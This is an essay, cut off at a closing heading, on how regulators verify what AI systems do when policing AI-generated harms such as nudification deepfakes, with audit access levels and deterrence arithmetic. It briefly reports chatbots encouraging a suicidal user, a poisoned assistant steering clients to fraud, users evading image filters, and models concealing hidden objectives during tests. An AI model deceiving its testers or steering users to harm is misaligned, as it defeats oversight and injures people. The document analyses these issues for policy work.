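# Verifying what AI systems do as a basis for regulating AI-generated harms

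## What a regulator has to establish about an AI system

The regulation of AI-generated harms deals with injuries people suffer from images, video, speech or text that an AI system produced. Data protection authorities, media and consumer regulators, prosecutors and courts do this work, along with new AI offices in some places. Critics often complain that these bodies act late or to little effect, but they disagree about why. Some think the cause is that nobody outside the company can check what its system did, what protections it had, or whether a promised repair works. Others blame the rules on harmful content, liability law, or the regulators themselves.

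AI systems can injure people through their outputs, but the evidence lies in different places, as three examples show. A man uses an image generator to turn a photograph of a classmate into a realistic nude picture of her and posts it online. (Using AI to turn a picture of a real person into a nude or sexual image is called nudification.) Anyone who receives the picture can see what is wrong with it. A teenager tells a chatbot that she wants to die, and the chatbot goes along with the idea instead of pointing her to a crisis line. That conversation is stored on her phone and on the company's servers. A user asks a chatbot about a local official and reads, falsely, that the official went to prison for fraud. That accusation may appear once, to one reader, in words the system never produces again.

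### Rules about outputs and rules about systems

An output rule is a legal rule triggered by a particular harmful output. Defamation law, which covers false accusations, is an old example. A recent example is the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which makes it a crime to knowingly publish online a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publisher intends harm or causes it. A digital forgery is a computer-made intimate image that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. The statute exempts matters of public concern and anything the person voluntarily exposed in public. It also requires platforms to remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. To apply these rules, an official needs the picture and must know who appears in it, whether that person consented, who posted it, and what harm followed,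 but does not need to know how the image generator works.

A system rule concerns how a company builds a system, or how the system behaves in general. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, contains such a rule. It bans systems that generate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban applies to a provider, the company that develops a system or places it on the market, in two situations. The first is when the system is intended to generate such material. The second is when the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

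A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a harmful output. The regulation's preamble lists measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. One nude picture shows only that the system produced such an image once. To prove a breach under the ban's second branch, the authority must also show that others could reproduce the result and that the safeguards fell short.

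California's *SB 243* (2025) sets a system rule for the case of the suicidal user. Operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts. They must publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they issued. An official can check in a minute whether a protocol is on the website, but it is much harder to find out whether the chatbot still follows it four hundred messages into a conversation. The yearly count is of limited help because it leaves out users who should have received a referral and did not.

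### Events, rates and properties

Verification means establishing a claim about a system's behaviour with evidence that does not depend on the claimant's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word slightly more loosely, for confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. The source of the evidence matters in regulation because the claimant is usually the company under investigation. If a company reports that its filter blocks 99 per cent of nudification requests and attaches its own test results, a regulator who accepts the figure is still relying on the company.

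Verification is also narrower than openness and different from an audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes transparency, the availability of information about a system, from whether the system can be independently assessed. A company can publish a lot of information that nobody can check. An audit is a structured examination of a system or company, against a stated standard, by someone other than the team that built it. The auditor may still work for the same company, and the paper notes that companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders. An internal audit may therefore improve the product without verifying anything for a regulator.

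What the regulator wants to verify may be an event, a rate or a property of the system.

An event is something the system did, such as producing a particular picture for a particular user on a particular date. The natural evidence for an event is a record made at the time. Repeating the request later proves little, because generative systems can by chance respond differently to the same input, and the provider may have changed the model since.

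The rate at which a system produces illegal pictures depends on which requests are counted. A service might produce one in every hundred thousand requests overall, but one in every five requests to undress a real person. Testing also leaves uncertainty about the rate. If a tester makes *n* independent attempts to get an illegal picture and all of them fail, the true success rate *p* could still be as high as the value that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or roughly 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. A thousand failed attempts are therefore consistent with a rate of up to 0.3 per cent, which would mean up to 3,000 pictures a day on a service that receives a million such requests daily. This bound holds only if the tester's requests resemble those of real users, some of whom are persistent and share tricks with one another.

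Most importantly, a regulator has to establish whether a safeguard exists and works. A refusal on the screen may come from the model's training, a filter on the request, a filter on the picture, or a block that an engineer has just switched on and can switch off again. The safeguard also has to hold up against people who try to get round it, and the preamble to the European Union ban expressly takes foreseeable circumvention into account.

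Establishing an event, a rate or a property does not establish the other two. A service with no safeguards can have a very low rate across all requests because few of its users want such pictures. A service with excellent safeguards can still produce a picture that reaches somebody's employer. To enforce output rules, a regulator mostly has to establish events. Where the harmful material is not the system's purpose, the European ban requires a regulator to establish something close to a rate (whether the outcome is reproducible) and a property (whether the safeguards are adequate), and both are harder to see from outside than events.

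### What an outsider can see

How much of this an outsider can establish depends on their access to the system. The usual terms for types of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines them for AI.

Black-box access lets a tester send inputs to a system and see its outputs, and nothing more. Anyone with an account has it. Testers can use it to show that the system produces a harmful output today, and to estimate how often it does so on the inputs they thought to try. They cannot use it to study a filter separately from the model behind it, or to see how the system behaved before they tested it.

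The next kind of access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box", covers source code, training data, deployment details, and the results of the company's own tests. These documents can show what the company knew and when, and which safeguards it chose to install. Logs of requests and outputs are the best evidence of a past event. But the company wrote the documents and keeps the logs, so a regulator who has only these needs a reason to trust them.

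Partial internal access, often called grey-box access, lets an evaluator see some of a model's internals, such as its activations or the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. The evaluator can use those probabilities to guide the search for inputs that defeat a safeguard. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also counts the ability to fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues reserve that for fuller access.

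White-box access means being able to inspect the model's internal computations and its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. An evaluator with this access can run stronger attacks, look for the mechanism behind a behaviour, and fine-tune the model to see whether an ability that seemed absent was only dormant. White-box access is the best kind for studying a property of the model, but it is poorly suited to establishing an event, since weights contain no record of who asked for what. The evaluator must also confirm that the public service runs the same weights.

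*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that outside researchers mostly work with black-box access to AI systems, while the company's own teams have fuller access. It adds that users and researchers sometimes see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) examines an invented incident from three positions. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider has the weights and training data, and links the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has the logs and prompts but cannot see inside the model (the paper's "grey-box" access), and reaches a medium-confidence account of what happened on its side. The regulator sees only outputs and cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what somebody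 fed it. It then learns that the provider has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun assigned these confidence levels by judgement rather than measurement, so the example is only an illustration. But the paper is right that much of the evidence closest to an incident disappears within moments unless somebody was already recording it, and that the evidence that lasts stays with the provider.

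More access buys more confidence and costs more. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies:

| Level | Typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks of querying the system, with some non-public information | Failures that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
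| 2 | Months of partial internal access, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas nobody sampled |
| 3 | Years of white-box access and monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous verification, including of hardware | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

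They estimated that the first level would cost very roughly $300,000 to $600,000 per engagement and the second $1 million or more, and in January 2026 they considered the top two not yet feasible. They had large developers in mind. For an authority dealing with dozens of small image sites, even the first level is disproportionately expensive in most cases.

### From harm to sanction

Between an injury and any consequence for the provider there are five links, and all of them have to hold:

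1. A rule covers the harm.
2. Someone establishes the facts.
3. Someone traces the output to a provider.
4. An authority or court judges the provider's conduct against a standard.
5. A sanction or remedy takes effect.

Suppose a website called Photomill lets users upload a photograph and describe the changes they want. A man uploads a picture of a former colleague, asks for a nude version, and sends the result to a group chat at her workplace. In each version of the case that follows, the picture and the injury are the same, and Photomill is not held responsible.

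An AI-generated intimate image may escape regulation because no rule applies to it. The country's law on intimate images covers photographs and recordings, and a synthetic picture is neither. Newer laws cover synthetic pictures but have limits of their own. The European ban, for example, does not cover realistic pictures that leave the intimate parts hidden, such as a picture of someone in underwear.

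Suppose instead that the European ban applies. In May, the authority opens a case about a picture from March. Photomill replies that its filter was running in March and that the man used a trick its engineers have since blocked. An inspector enters the same request and gets a refusal. The refusal is equally consistent with Photomill's account and with Photomill having had no filter until the complaint arrived. Photomill deleted its logs after thirty days, so the inspector can't use them to check which is true.

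In another version of the case, the man used a phone app instead of Photomill's website. The app forwards each request to whichever of several image models, including Photomill's, is cheapest at that moment. Its developer kept no record of which model handled each request and has stopped replying to letters. The authority knows that some provider's safeguards failed but cannot tell whose.

In another version of the case, the logs still exist and nobody disputes them. Photomill's filter stopped 97 of every 100 such requests in March, but it missed this one. Competitors' filters do about as well. The authority decides that the safeguards were reasonable and adequate, and closes the case. Even with more evidence, some people would call that a failure of regulation, while others would say that the rule did what its drafters intended and that no safeguard is perfect.

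Finally, suppose there was no filter, the logs prove it, and the authority imposes a fine. The maximum under the European ban is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). If Photomill takes in €500,000 a year, it faces at most €35,000. It has no office or bank account in the Union, ignores the letter, and reopens under another address within the week, while the picture remains in the group chat.

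Better evidence would have changed the outcome in the case of the deleted logs, and probably in the case of the app, because where a picture came from is a matter of fact. It would not have helped the woman in the other three cases. If prosecutors had pursued the man who sent the picture under an output rule like the one the U.S. Congress passed, they would not have needed to consider the state of Photomill's filter.

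There are four views on which link usually fails. The verification-first view is that regulation of AI-generated harms fails mainly because outsiders cannot check behaviour. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, similarly argues that current governance assumes a means of verification that only partly exists. The output-first view is that law should apply to the harmful output or the feature that produces it, which anyone can usually see without inspecting the system. The liability view is that when nobody can establish a fact, the law should count that against the provider, so Photomill's missing logs would count against Photomill. The enforcement view is that regulators usually know enough already, but fail because they lack will, reach or resources.

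## The case that regulation fails because behaviour cannot be checked

The bluntest version of the verification-first view comes from the VeritasChain Standards Organization, a Tokyo body that develops record-keeping standards for automated trading and other uses of AI. In January 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot made by the company xAI, were producing sexual images of real people, some of them minors, in very large numbers. In *The Grok Scandal Proves AI Needs Cryptographic Audit Trails*, the organisation told its readers that the outrage was really about "unverifiability" and not about explicit content. It listed four questions that nobody outside xAI could answer:

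- How many images did Grok generate?
- Which safety filters existed, and why did they fail?
- When did xAI detect the problem?
- Is xAI actually enforcing the new restrictions?

This is an unconvincing account of why people were angry. The article itself quotes the British prime minister calling the affair "shameful" and the European Union calling it "illegal", and both were talking about the pictures. But the questions are good, and an authority that has to judge xAI's safeguards would need most of the answers.

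The VeritasChain Standards Organization's *Why AI Systems Need a "Flight Recorder" for Content They Refuse* gives three reasons to distrust a company's own answers. The company wins customers and avoids scrutiny by overstating how safe its product is. It alone holds the full records, so it can choose which figures to publish. And nobody can refute a statement such as "we blocked millions of harmful requests", because refused requests leave no trace outside the company's servers. The last reason matters most here, because victims and journalists can collect the pictures that got through but cannot work out what share of requests the filter stopped.

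The organisation has an interest in this diagnosis because it maintains a protocol for tamper-evident logs and recommends such logs as the remedy in both articles. Kamimura (2026) has submitted a related framework, *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The submission is only an informational draft, which anyone may submit, and it expires in January 2027. The organisation's interest doesn't weaken the four questions, but it may explain why it treats a failure of content moderation as a failure of logging. The organisation also concedes in the Grok article that a system using the protocol could continue to generate harmful content and log it.

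### Verifiable claims and outside audits

Almost six years earlier, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) had made a more careful case in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They observed that more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders were poorly placed to tell whether any of them acted on those principles. They proposed that developers instead make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. "We will act in society's interests" is too vague to qualify, but "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" does because someone could catch the company breaking it.

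They gave three reasons for wanting such claims. People affected by AI could examine what developers say and reduce their own risk. Governments, users and campaigners could raise their standards for responsible conduct. Developers would be under less pressure to cut corners, because a company that cannot see whether its rivals are spending on safety has reason to fear that they aren't, and that it will fall behind if it does.

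A method borrowed from safety engineering divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence. For an image generator, the claim might be that the service does not undress real people. The evidence might be ten thousand test requests, and the argument would explain why those requests resemble the ones users send. A critic can then attack the weak part, which in practice is often the argument, since a company can run many tests that no determined user would try.

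Brundage and colleagues narrowed the proposal to outside audits in their 2026 paper on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). They think publishing more information will not be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many details confidential and it takes an expert to interpret the rest. An auditor could see the confidential material and publish only a conclusion. When the group surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access. Assessments were one-off, even though companies frequently update their systems, and developers had considerable influence over what evaluators with private information examined and published.

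The 2026 paper adds that careful developers pay for safety work, while careless ones can make the same claims for less money. If customers cannot tell the two apart, careful developers get no return on that spending. Economists call this adverse selection, and audits would counter it by showing customers which developers are careful.

Many of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they too have a stake in the remedy. The paper covers non-consensual intimate images and the facilitation of self-harm, but it leaves out models that anyone can download and companies that only build on other people's models. A nudification site that runs on a downloaded model is outside its scope for both reasons.

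Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, ask what a regulator should check before allowing an AI system into sensitive work such as medicine, lending or criminal justice. The fallacy of the title is the belief that regulators should make explaining a model's inner workings the deciding condition. Societies license surgeons without a theory of how a surgeon's mind works. They rely on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw the licence. Konrad and colleagues propose a comparable standard for AI, which they call Verification Coverage:

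| Component | What it asks | Suggested measure |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much real use falls within the authorised purpose? | Share of logged requests inside the declared scope |
| Verifier strength | Can anyone check the outputs? | Whether a check exists for each output |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone notice failures after release? | A statistically valid surveillance plan |
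| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | An identifiable party in the deployment record |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | A documented route, with response times and outcomes |
| Revocation readiness | Are there set triggers for withdrawing the system? | Thresholds, a named decision-maker and the time taken to act |

Each component scores one if it is present and properly documented, and zero if not. Authorisation depends on the lowest score, so a single zero blocks it. In medicine, the weak component is monitoring. Konrad and colleagues cite a review which found that only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the U.S. Food and Drug Administration had a forward-looking study of performance after release. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an audit for bias but gives rejected applicants no real way to challenge the decision.

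The standard concerns permission to use AI in high-stakes work, and Konrad and colleagues do not discuss deepfakes, but it can readily be applied to them. Suppose Photomill, the imaginary image site, kept perfect logs and monitored its filter closely, but gave the woman in the picture no way to complain. It would score zero on contestability and fail. The paper thus uses the word "verification" broadly. The first three components concern facts about the system and its use, while the other three concern who answers for the system, who can object and who can switch it off. A regulator could know every fact about how Photomill works and is used even if none of those last three were in place.

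### The argument in steps

Holders of the verification-first view seldom set out the whole argument. It needs roughly these steps:

1. A system rule changes what a company does only if the company expects breaking the rule to cost more than obeying it. (Empirical, and widely assumed.)
2. The expected cost depends on how likely an authority is to prove a breach. (True by the definition of an expected cost.)
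3. To prove a breach, the authority needs facts about events, rates and safeguards, and the company holds most of them. (Empirical.)
4. Outsiders cannot establish those facts without relying on the company's word. (Empirical.)
5. The company's word is unreliable when an honest answer would be expensive. (Empirical.)
6. Proof is therefore unlikely, and breaking the rule often pays. (Follows from the steps above, unless the fine is large enough to make up for the low chance of proof.)
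7. No other fault, such as a missing rule, a timid regulator or a company beyond the law's reach, accounts for more of the failures. (Empirical.)

The conclusion is the verification-first view itself.

There is good evidence that companies hold facts that outsiders cannot obtain. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied laws that require developers to describe their training data, including California's AB 2013, and found what they call an enforcement gap between the disclosures and the means to check them. Querying the finished model seldom settles whether a disclosure is true, because a model can learn from a document without reproducing it, and no query will reveal whether the people in the data consented. The study concerns data rather than outputs, but the preamble to the European ban on nudification systems counts cleaning the training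 data as a safeguard. If a provider says it removed nude pictures before training, outsiders would have the same difficulty checking that claim.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, listed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each, they compared the access its evidence depends on with the access independent evaluators routinely get. The two did not fully match in any of the seven they examined most closely. They rated California's SB-53 worst because it kept an earlier, vetoed bill's concern with catastrophic risk but dropped that bill's requirement for a third party's judgement on safety.

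However, their argument is about claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during a test produces the same record as a model that never had one. They think behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower properties with moderate consequences. Whether a filter blocks nudification seems much closer to that kind of property, so their paper supports the verification-first view on deepfakes less than its title suggests.

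Regulators find it harder to establish whether a promised repair works. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a regulator may identify a breach without learning much about whether the system will repeat it. To judge the company's plan for preventing a repeat, the regulator has to understand why the failure happened. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a more awkward problem with systems that companies use only internally, where an authority must know a system's capabilities to show that the law covers it, but cannot demand that information until it has shown that the law does. An authority investigating a public image generator at least knows that the system exists.

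Most of the evidence on whether companies' own reports can be trusted comes from other industries. Brundage and colleagues cite the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators had left too much of the certification to the manufacturer, and the collapses of Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts had passed outside audits. The accounting cases are a reason to distrust what companies report and also to doubt that hiring an auditor solves the problem, particularly when the auditor earns most of its income from a few large clients.

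### What a low chance of proof does to a fine

The idea that breaking the rule often pays comes from a simple calculation, which Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. If a company gains *g* by breaking a rule and faces a fine *f* with probability *p*, the fine deters it when *p* × *f* is greater than *g*. Polinsky and Shavell describe *p* as the probability of detection. For AI systems, "probability of proof" makes more sense, because everybody may know that a picture exists without anyone being able to show that the safeguards were inadequate.

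Suppose a company gains €10 million by skipping safeguards, and the fine for doing so is €50 million. If the authority has a 10 per cent chance of proving the breach, the expected fine is €5 million, so the company profits by breaking the rule. At 30 per cent, the expected fine is €15 million, and it does better to comply. The break-even point is 20 per cent. In this example, a modest improvement in the evidence is enough to make the company comply under the same rule and fine.

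One objection is that tripling the fine would have the same effect, since a 10 per cent chance of a €150 million fine also has an expected cost of €15 million. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that the state should prefer this approach. Inspectors cost money, whereas a fine only transfers it, so the cheapest policy is to set the highest possible fine and catch fewer offenders. On that reasoning, governments could do without auditors and logs and raise the fines for AI companies instead.

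Governments have already raised fines to some extent, but the law also caps them. The European nudification ban limits fines to 7 per cent of turnover, so the €50 million in the example is already the maximum for a company with a turnover of about €715 million. An authority that wanted to fine such a company €150 million would first need new legislation, whereas it can try to improve its evidence under existing law.

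A company also cannot pay more than it has. If a violation has a 10 per cent chance of being proved, the fine must exceed €100 million to outweigh a gain of €10 million. If the company owns only €60 million, raising the fine above that amount adds no deterrence. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) applies the same limit in a model of providers that promise to pay customers when their AI fails. If a customer can prove only half of the failures, the provider must promise twice the loss to compensate the customer fully on average, and that promise is worth no more than the capital the customer can reach. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, but the point about limited assets has been standard in the economics of law since the 1980s.

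The authority may also fine innocent companies. Suppose it investigates 30 per cent of companies and, among those, wrongly clears a fifth of the guilty ones and wrongly fines a fifth of the innocent ones. With a fine of €50 million, a guilty company expects to pay €12 million and an innocent one €3 million. Breaking the rule therefore adds €9 million to the expected fine but brings in €10 million, so the fine fails to deter. In general, if *a* is the share of investigated guilty companies that the authority wrongly clears and *b* the share of investigated innocent ones it wrongly fines, a company obeys when *p* × (1 − *a* − *b*) × *f* exceeds *g*, where *p* is now the chance of an investigation. Polinsky and Shavell note that both kinds of mistake weaken deterrence.

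A higher fine would restore the deterrent, but it would also do more harm to innocent companies fined by mistake. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) treats this harm as growing faster than the fine. For example, an innocent company might survive a wrongful fine of €50 million but close after one of €150 million. The model is about applicants who game a scoring system, so only its structure carries over to AI companies. It still shows why one policy can be worse than another that deters equally well, because it can do more harm to the innocent.

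Another reply is that a fine is seldom a company's only loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models companies as complying when compliance costs less than *ρ*(*F* + *L*), where *ρ* is the probability of detection, *F* the fine and *L* the company's other losses. If detection would also cost the company in the example €20 million in lost business, tripling the fine would raise its expected loss from €7 million to €17 million. Tripling the probability of detection would raise it to €21 million, because the expected loss of business would triple too.

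Together these replies show that bigger fines cannot fully replace better evidence, but better evidence cannot deter a breach that gains a company more than the maximum fine. If Photomill gains €40,000 by dropping its filter, even certain proof of the breach will not deter it, because its fine cannot exceed €35,000.

The probability of proof also depends on how often the authority opens a case and how often it then has enough evidence. If it opens a case after 40 per cent of breaches and has enough evidence in a quarter of those cases, the overall chance is 10 per cent. Perfect evidence would raise that to 40 per cent, enough to deter the larger company in the example. But if the authority opens a case after only 15 per cent of breaches, the expected fine is at most €7.5 million even with perfect evidence, and the company carries on. Better verification therefore helps most where regulators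 are already inclined to act.

### A central problem or a necessary part

People who stress verification make one of two claims. The strong claim is that most of the failures would disappear if outsiders could check behaviour, and that other reforms will achieve little until they can. The weak claim is that regulation needs verification to work, but also needs sound rules, real penalties and regulators willing to impose them.

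The VeritasChain articles make the strong claim or come close to it, while the researchers mostly make the weak one. In a 2020 footnote, Brundage and colleagues wrote that the ability to verify developers' claims would not be sufficient on its own, because some important claims cannot be verified and somebody must still align developers' incentives with the public interest. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues described auditing as a complement to regulation, useful only where there are meaningful standards to audit against and strong incentives to meet them. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from NTIA, the U.S. government's telecommunications agency, says that opacity can make it difficult to enforce the law and that regulators would have "an easier job" with more information and better evaluations. This position is more modest still, because it leaves open whether regulators could do the job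 without them.

The weak claim, that verification is necessary, is well supported for system rules, because an authority can hardly decide whether safeguards were adequate if it cannot find out what they were. The claim is too strong for output rules, which courts can usually apply without considering the safeguards.

The strong claim depends on the last step of the argument, that no other fault accounts for more of the failures, and none of these works tests that step. A test would examine real cases to see whether the authority lacked a fact it needed, or had the facts but lacked a rule, a defendant it could reach or the will to act. A regulator that knew enough and did nothing would be evidence against the strong claim, while a company that behaved badly for years and reformed once somebody could check its behaviour would support it.

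## The case for regulating harmful outputs and the features that produce them

The picture from Photomill would have humiliated the woman it showed whether the company had an excellent filter or none. The output-first view starts from cases like hers. Its supporters can agree that AI companies keep the important facts about their safeguards secret, but they think regulators do not often need those facts.

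An intimate deepfake takes much less work to investigate than a plane crash, because the image that did the harm is also the main evidence. The image proves that somebody made it, and the woman it shows can testify that it shows her and that she did not consent. Investigators still have to establish who made or shared it.

Legislatures can shorten the list of facts further. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, compared deepfake offences in different countries for the Northern Ireland Assembly. A range of countries punish people who share sexual deepfakes of adults, and a smaller but growing number punish people who make them. South Korea punishes creation with up to seven years in prison, and possession or viewing with up to three. Some of the newer offences do not require proof of a motive, which is hard to establish when the accused insists that the picture was a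 joke. In England and Wales, it is now a crime to intentionally create an intimate image of another person, or to ask for one, without that person's consent or a reasonable belief in it. Under this rule, the man who used Photomill would have committed the offence before he sent the picture to anyone, even if he meant it as a joke.

Spitfire News' *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?* discusses a woman, Brooke, whose selfie a stranger used Grok to edit. She could try to sue him for inflicting emotional distress or misusing her image, but she would first have to learn who he was, which may be difficult. This is a serious obstacle for her, but the missing information is about a user rather than the AI system. Courts have long ordered companies to hand over account records, which can be read without inspecting a model.

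### Removal within 48 hours

The removal duty in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* works even if nobody identifies the person responsible. The person in the picture sends the platform a signed request that gives the picture's location and states in good faith that she did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to take it down. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. consumer protection agency, explained in a notice carried by a local news site that the duty covers deepfakes as well as real photographs, and copies as well as the original (*FTC*, Hays Post, 2026).

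Platforms had a year from May 2025 to set up a procedure for these requests. When the year ran out in May 2026, the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directed victims to a website for reporting platforms that have missed the deadline.

A victim can check for herself whether a platform has complied with her removal request by opening the page two days after she sent it. If the picture is still there, her request and a dated screenshot make up most of the case, and an FTC official can open the same page. The platform may argue that the request was incomplete or never arrived, but keeping its moderation system secret does not help it. The FTC would find it harder to establish how often a platform meets the two-day deadline overall, because it hears mainly from people who complain.

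A more basic limitation is that the duty begins only after the harm and depends on victims to find and report the pictures. Suppose users of an image generator post 1,000 unlawful pictures a day, and victims report a tenth of them. Even if platforms remove every reported picture on time, 900 of each day's pictures stay online. If a filter stopped 90% of the pictures before anyone saw them, only 100 would be posted, and 90 would stay online after victims reported a tenth of those. Removal alone would achieve the same result only if victims reported 910 of the 1,000.

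### Rules about features

Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* uses this limitation to argue for a different kind of rule. It argues that platform law rests on a division of labour in which platforms supply hosting and search, and users supply the content. Regulators therefore wrote rules about removing posts and punishing the people who wrote them. When X built Grok into its platform, the platform began making content itself. Removing pictures one at a time does not address the source of the problem, because the feature keeps producing more and the cost of moderation grows with their number.

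The article proposes that the law should treat the feature itself as the violation. If a system produces unlawful pictures in response to trivial prompts and has no safeguards to prevent this, the provider would be at fault for offering that capability, even if the user is also at fault. Product liability law already takes this approach to dangerous designs, and competition law takes it to arrangements that make collusion easy, even where each individual act looks minor.

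The article rejects geoblocking, X's policy of refusing certain prompts only in some countries, for the same reason. A user in a country without the block can make a picture of a British woman, and it can reach her friends in Britain within minutes. The article argues that the block should apply to users worldwide, because what matters is whom the picture shows and where it circulates.

A feature rule suits a regulator with little access to the system. An inspector with an ordinary account can ask for a nude picture of a volunteer, and if the system repeatedly produces one, the inspector has shown that the feature exists. Showing that the feature is absent is much harder, since even a hundred refusals are compatible with a success rate of almost 3 per cent. A regulator can therefore open a case on black-box evidence, but will often need more evidence to close it.

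Governments have begun to adopt rules of this kind. The British Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) advises police on new offences that cover nudification tools themselves. The EU has also banned nudification apps. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, said "Now we are stopping it at source," in contrast to leaving victims to seek a remedy afterwards (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

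In the United States, another question is whether Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, also protects a platform's own image generator. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who drafted the first model statute on non-consensual intimate images in 2013, thinks a system that generates the picture is a co-creator. In The Politic's *Undressed by Algorithm*, Franks distinguishes this from passively hosting a picture somebody else made.

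The argument for regulating features is strongest for nudification because almost nobody needs a tool that turns photos of strangers into nudes. Just Security's article would extend the approach to models that write malware, impersonate particular people, produce targeted disinformation or explain how to make dangerous substances. It rejects the objection that these capabilities also have good uses, on the grounds that the law does not permit consumer products containing explosives just because explosives have legitimate applications. The comparison is weaker for malware, because a security engineer testing her employer's network may ask for the same code as an attacker, and a provider that refuses both prevents useful security testing.

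The article partly allows for this with the question of whether a capability should be available without "proportionate gating", meaning controls that match the danger. But once a company has installed a gate, the regulator must again examine safeguards to judge whether the gate is good enough. The feature rule avoids that task only when there is no gate, or when the feature has no legitimate use that would justify one.

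A rule about one company's feature also cannot remove the capability from the world. In the Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* (2026), an interviewee said in January that none of the other big models allowed what Grok allowed, but that many people with some knowledge of computer science could take a well-behaved model and train it on pornography. Making pictures this way would be harder than typing a request into a popular chatbot, so the rule would still have some value when the harm comes from large numbers of casual users.

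### When nobody disputes what the system produced

Just Security's article also argues that the main obstacle to regulation is a lack of agreement about which harms are serious enough to regulate aggressively. Authorities moved quickly on Grok because they did not have to persuade anyone that child sexual abuse material is harmful or that consent matters for intimate pictures. They only had to apply established prohibitions to a new way of making the pictures.

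If that is right, verification can do little about harms where no such agreement exists. Google's Gemini once generated pictures of Black and Asian Nazis, which Lawfare called "silly, but not remotely illegal". Elon Musk called the model's content "insane", and Google disabled the feature. Nobody disputed that Gemini had made the pictures, but people disagreed about what they should have looked like and what the errors revealed about Google's priorities. Gemini's logs might have shown how the pictures came about, but they could not have settled how an image generator should balance diversity against historical accuracy.

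Measurement helps with political bias, which is usually a pattern across many outputs. Suppose a chatbot refuses 30 per cent of requests for jokes about one party's leader and 10 per cent of requests for jokes about another's. Testers can establish both figures from outside. People may still disagree about whether the gap is bias, because the requests about the first leader may have been nastier or that leader may have been the victim of a recent attack. Somebody has to define equal treatment before the figures can count as evidence of unequal treatment.

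Whether a chatbot's statement is defamatory often depends on facts that can't be found by inspecting the model. If a chatbot tells a user that a local official went to prison for fraud, the claim has to be checked against court records, not the model's weights. A judge may also have to decide whether a reasonable reader would take the sentence as fact, given the warning under the chat window that the system makes mistakes. What counts as hate speech depends even more on context and country. A sentence denying the Holocaust can be a crime in Germany and protected speech in the United States, and the same words may appear in a history lesson about denial.

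Contested standards limit what verification can settle, but internal evidence still matters in some of these disputes, especially where liability depends on what the company knew. A screenshot of text is easy to forge, so an official who sues the provider may need its logs to prove that the chatbot wrote the accusation. Under American law, a public official must also show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Earlier complaints about the same falsehood could help show this, but the company could keep them secret.

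### The free-expression objections

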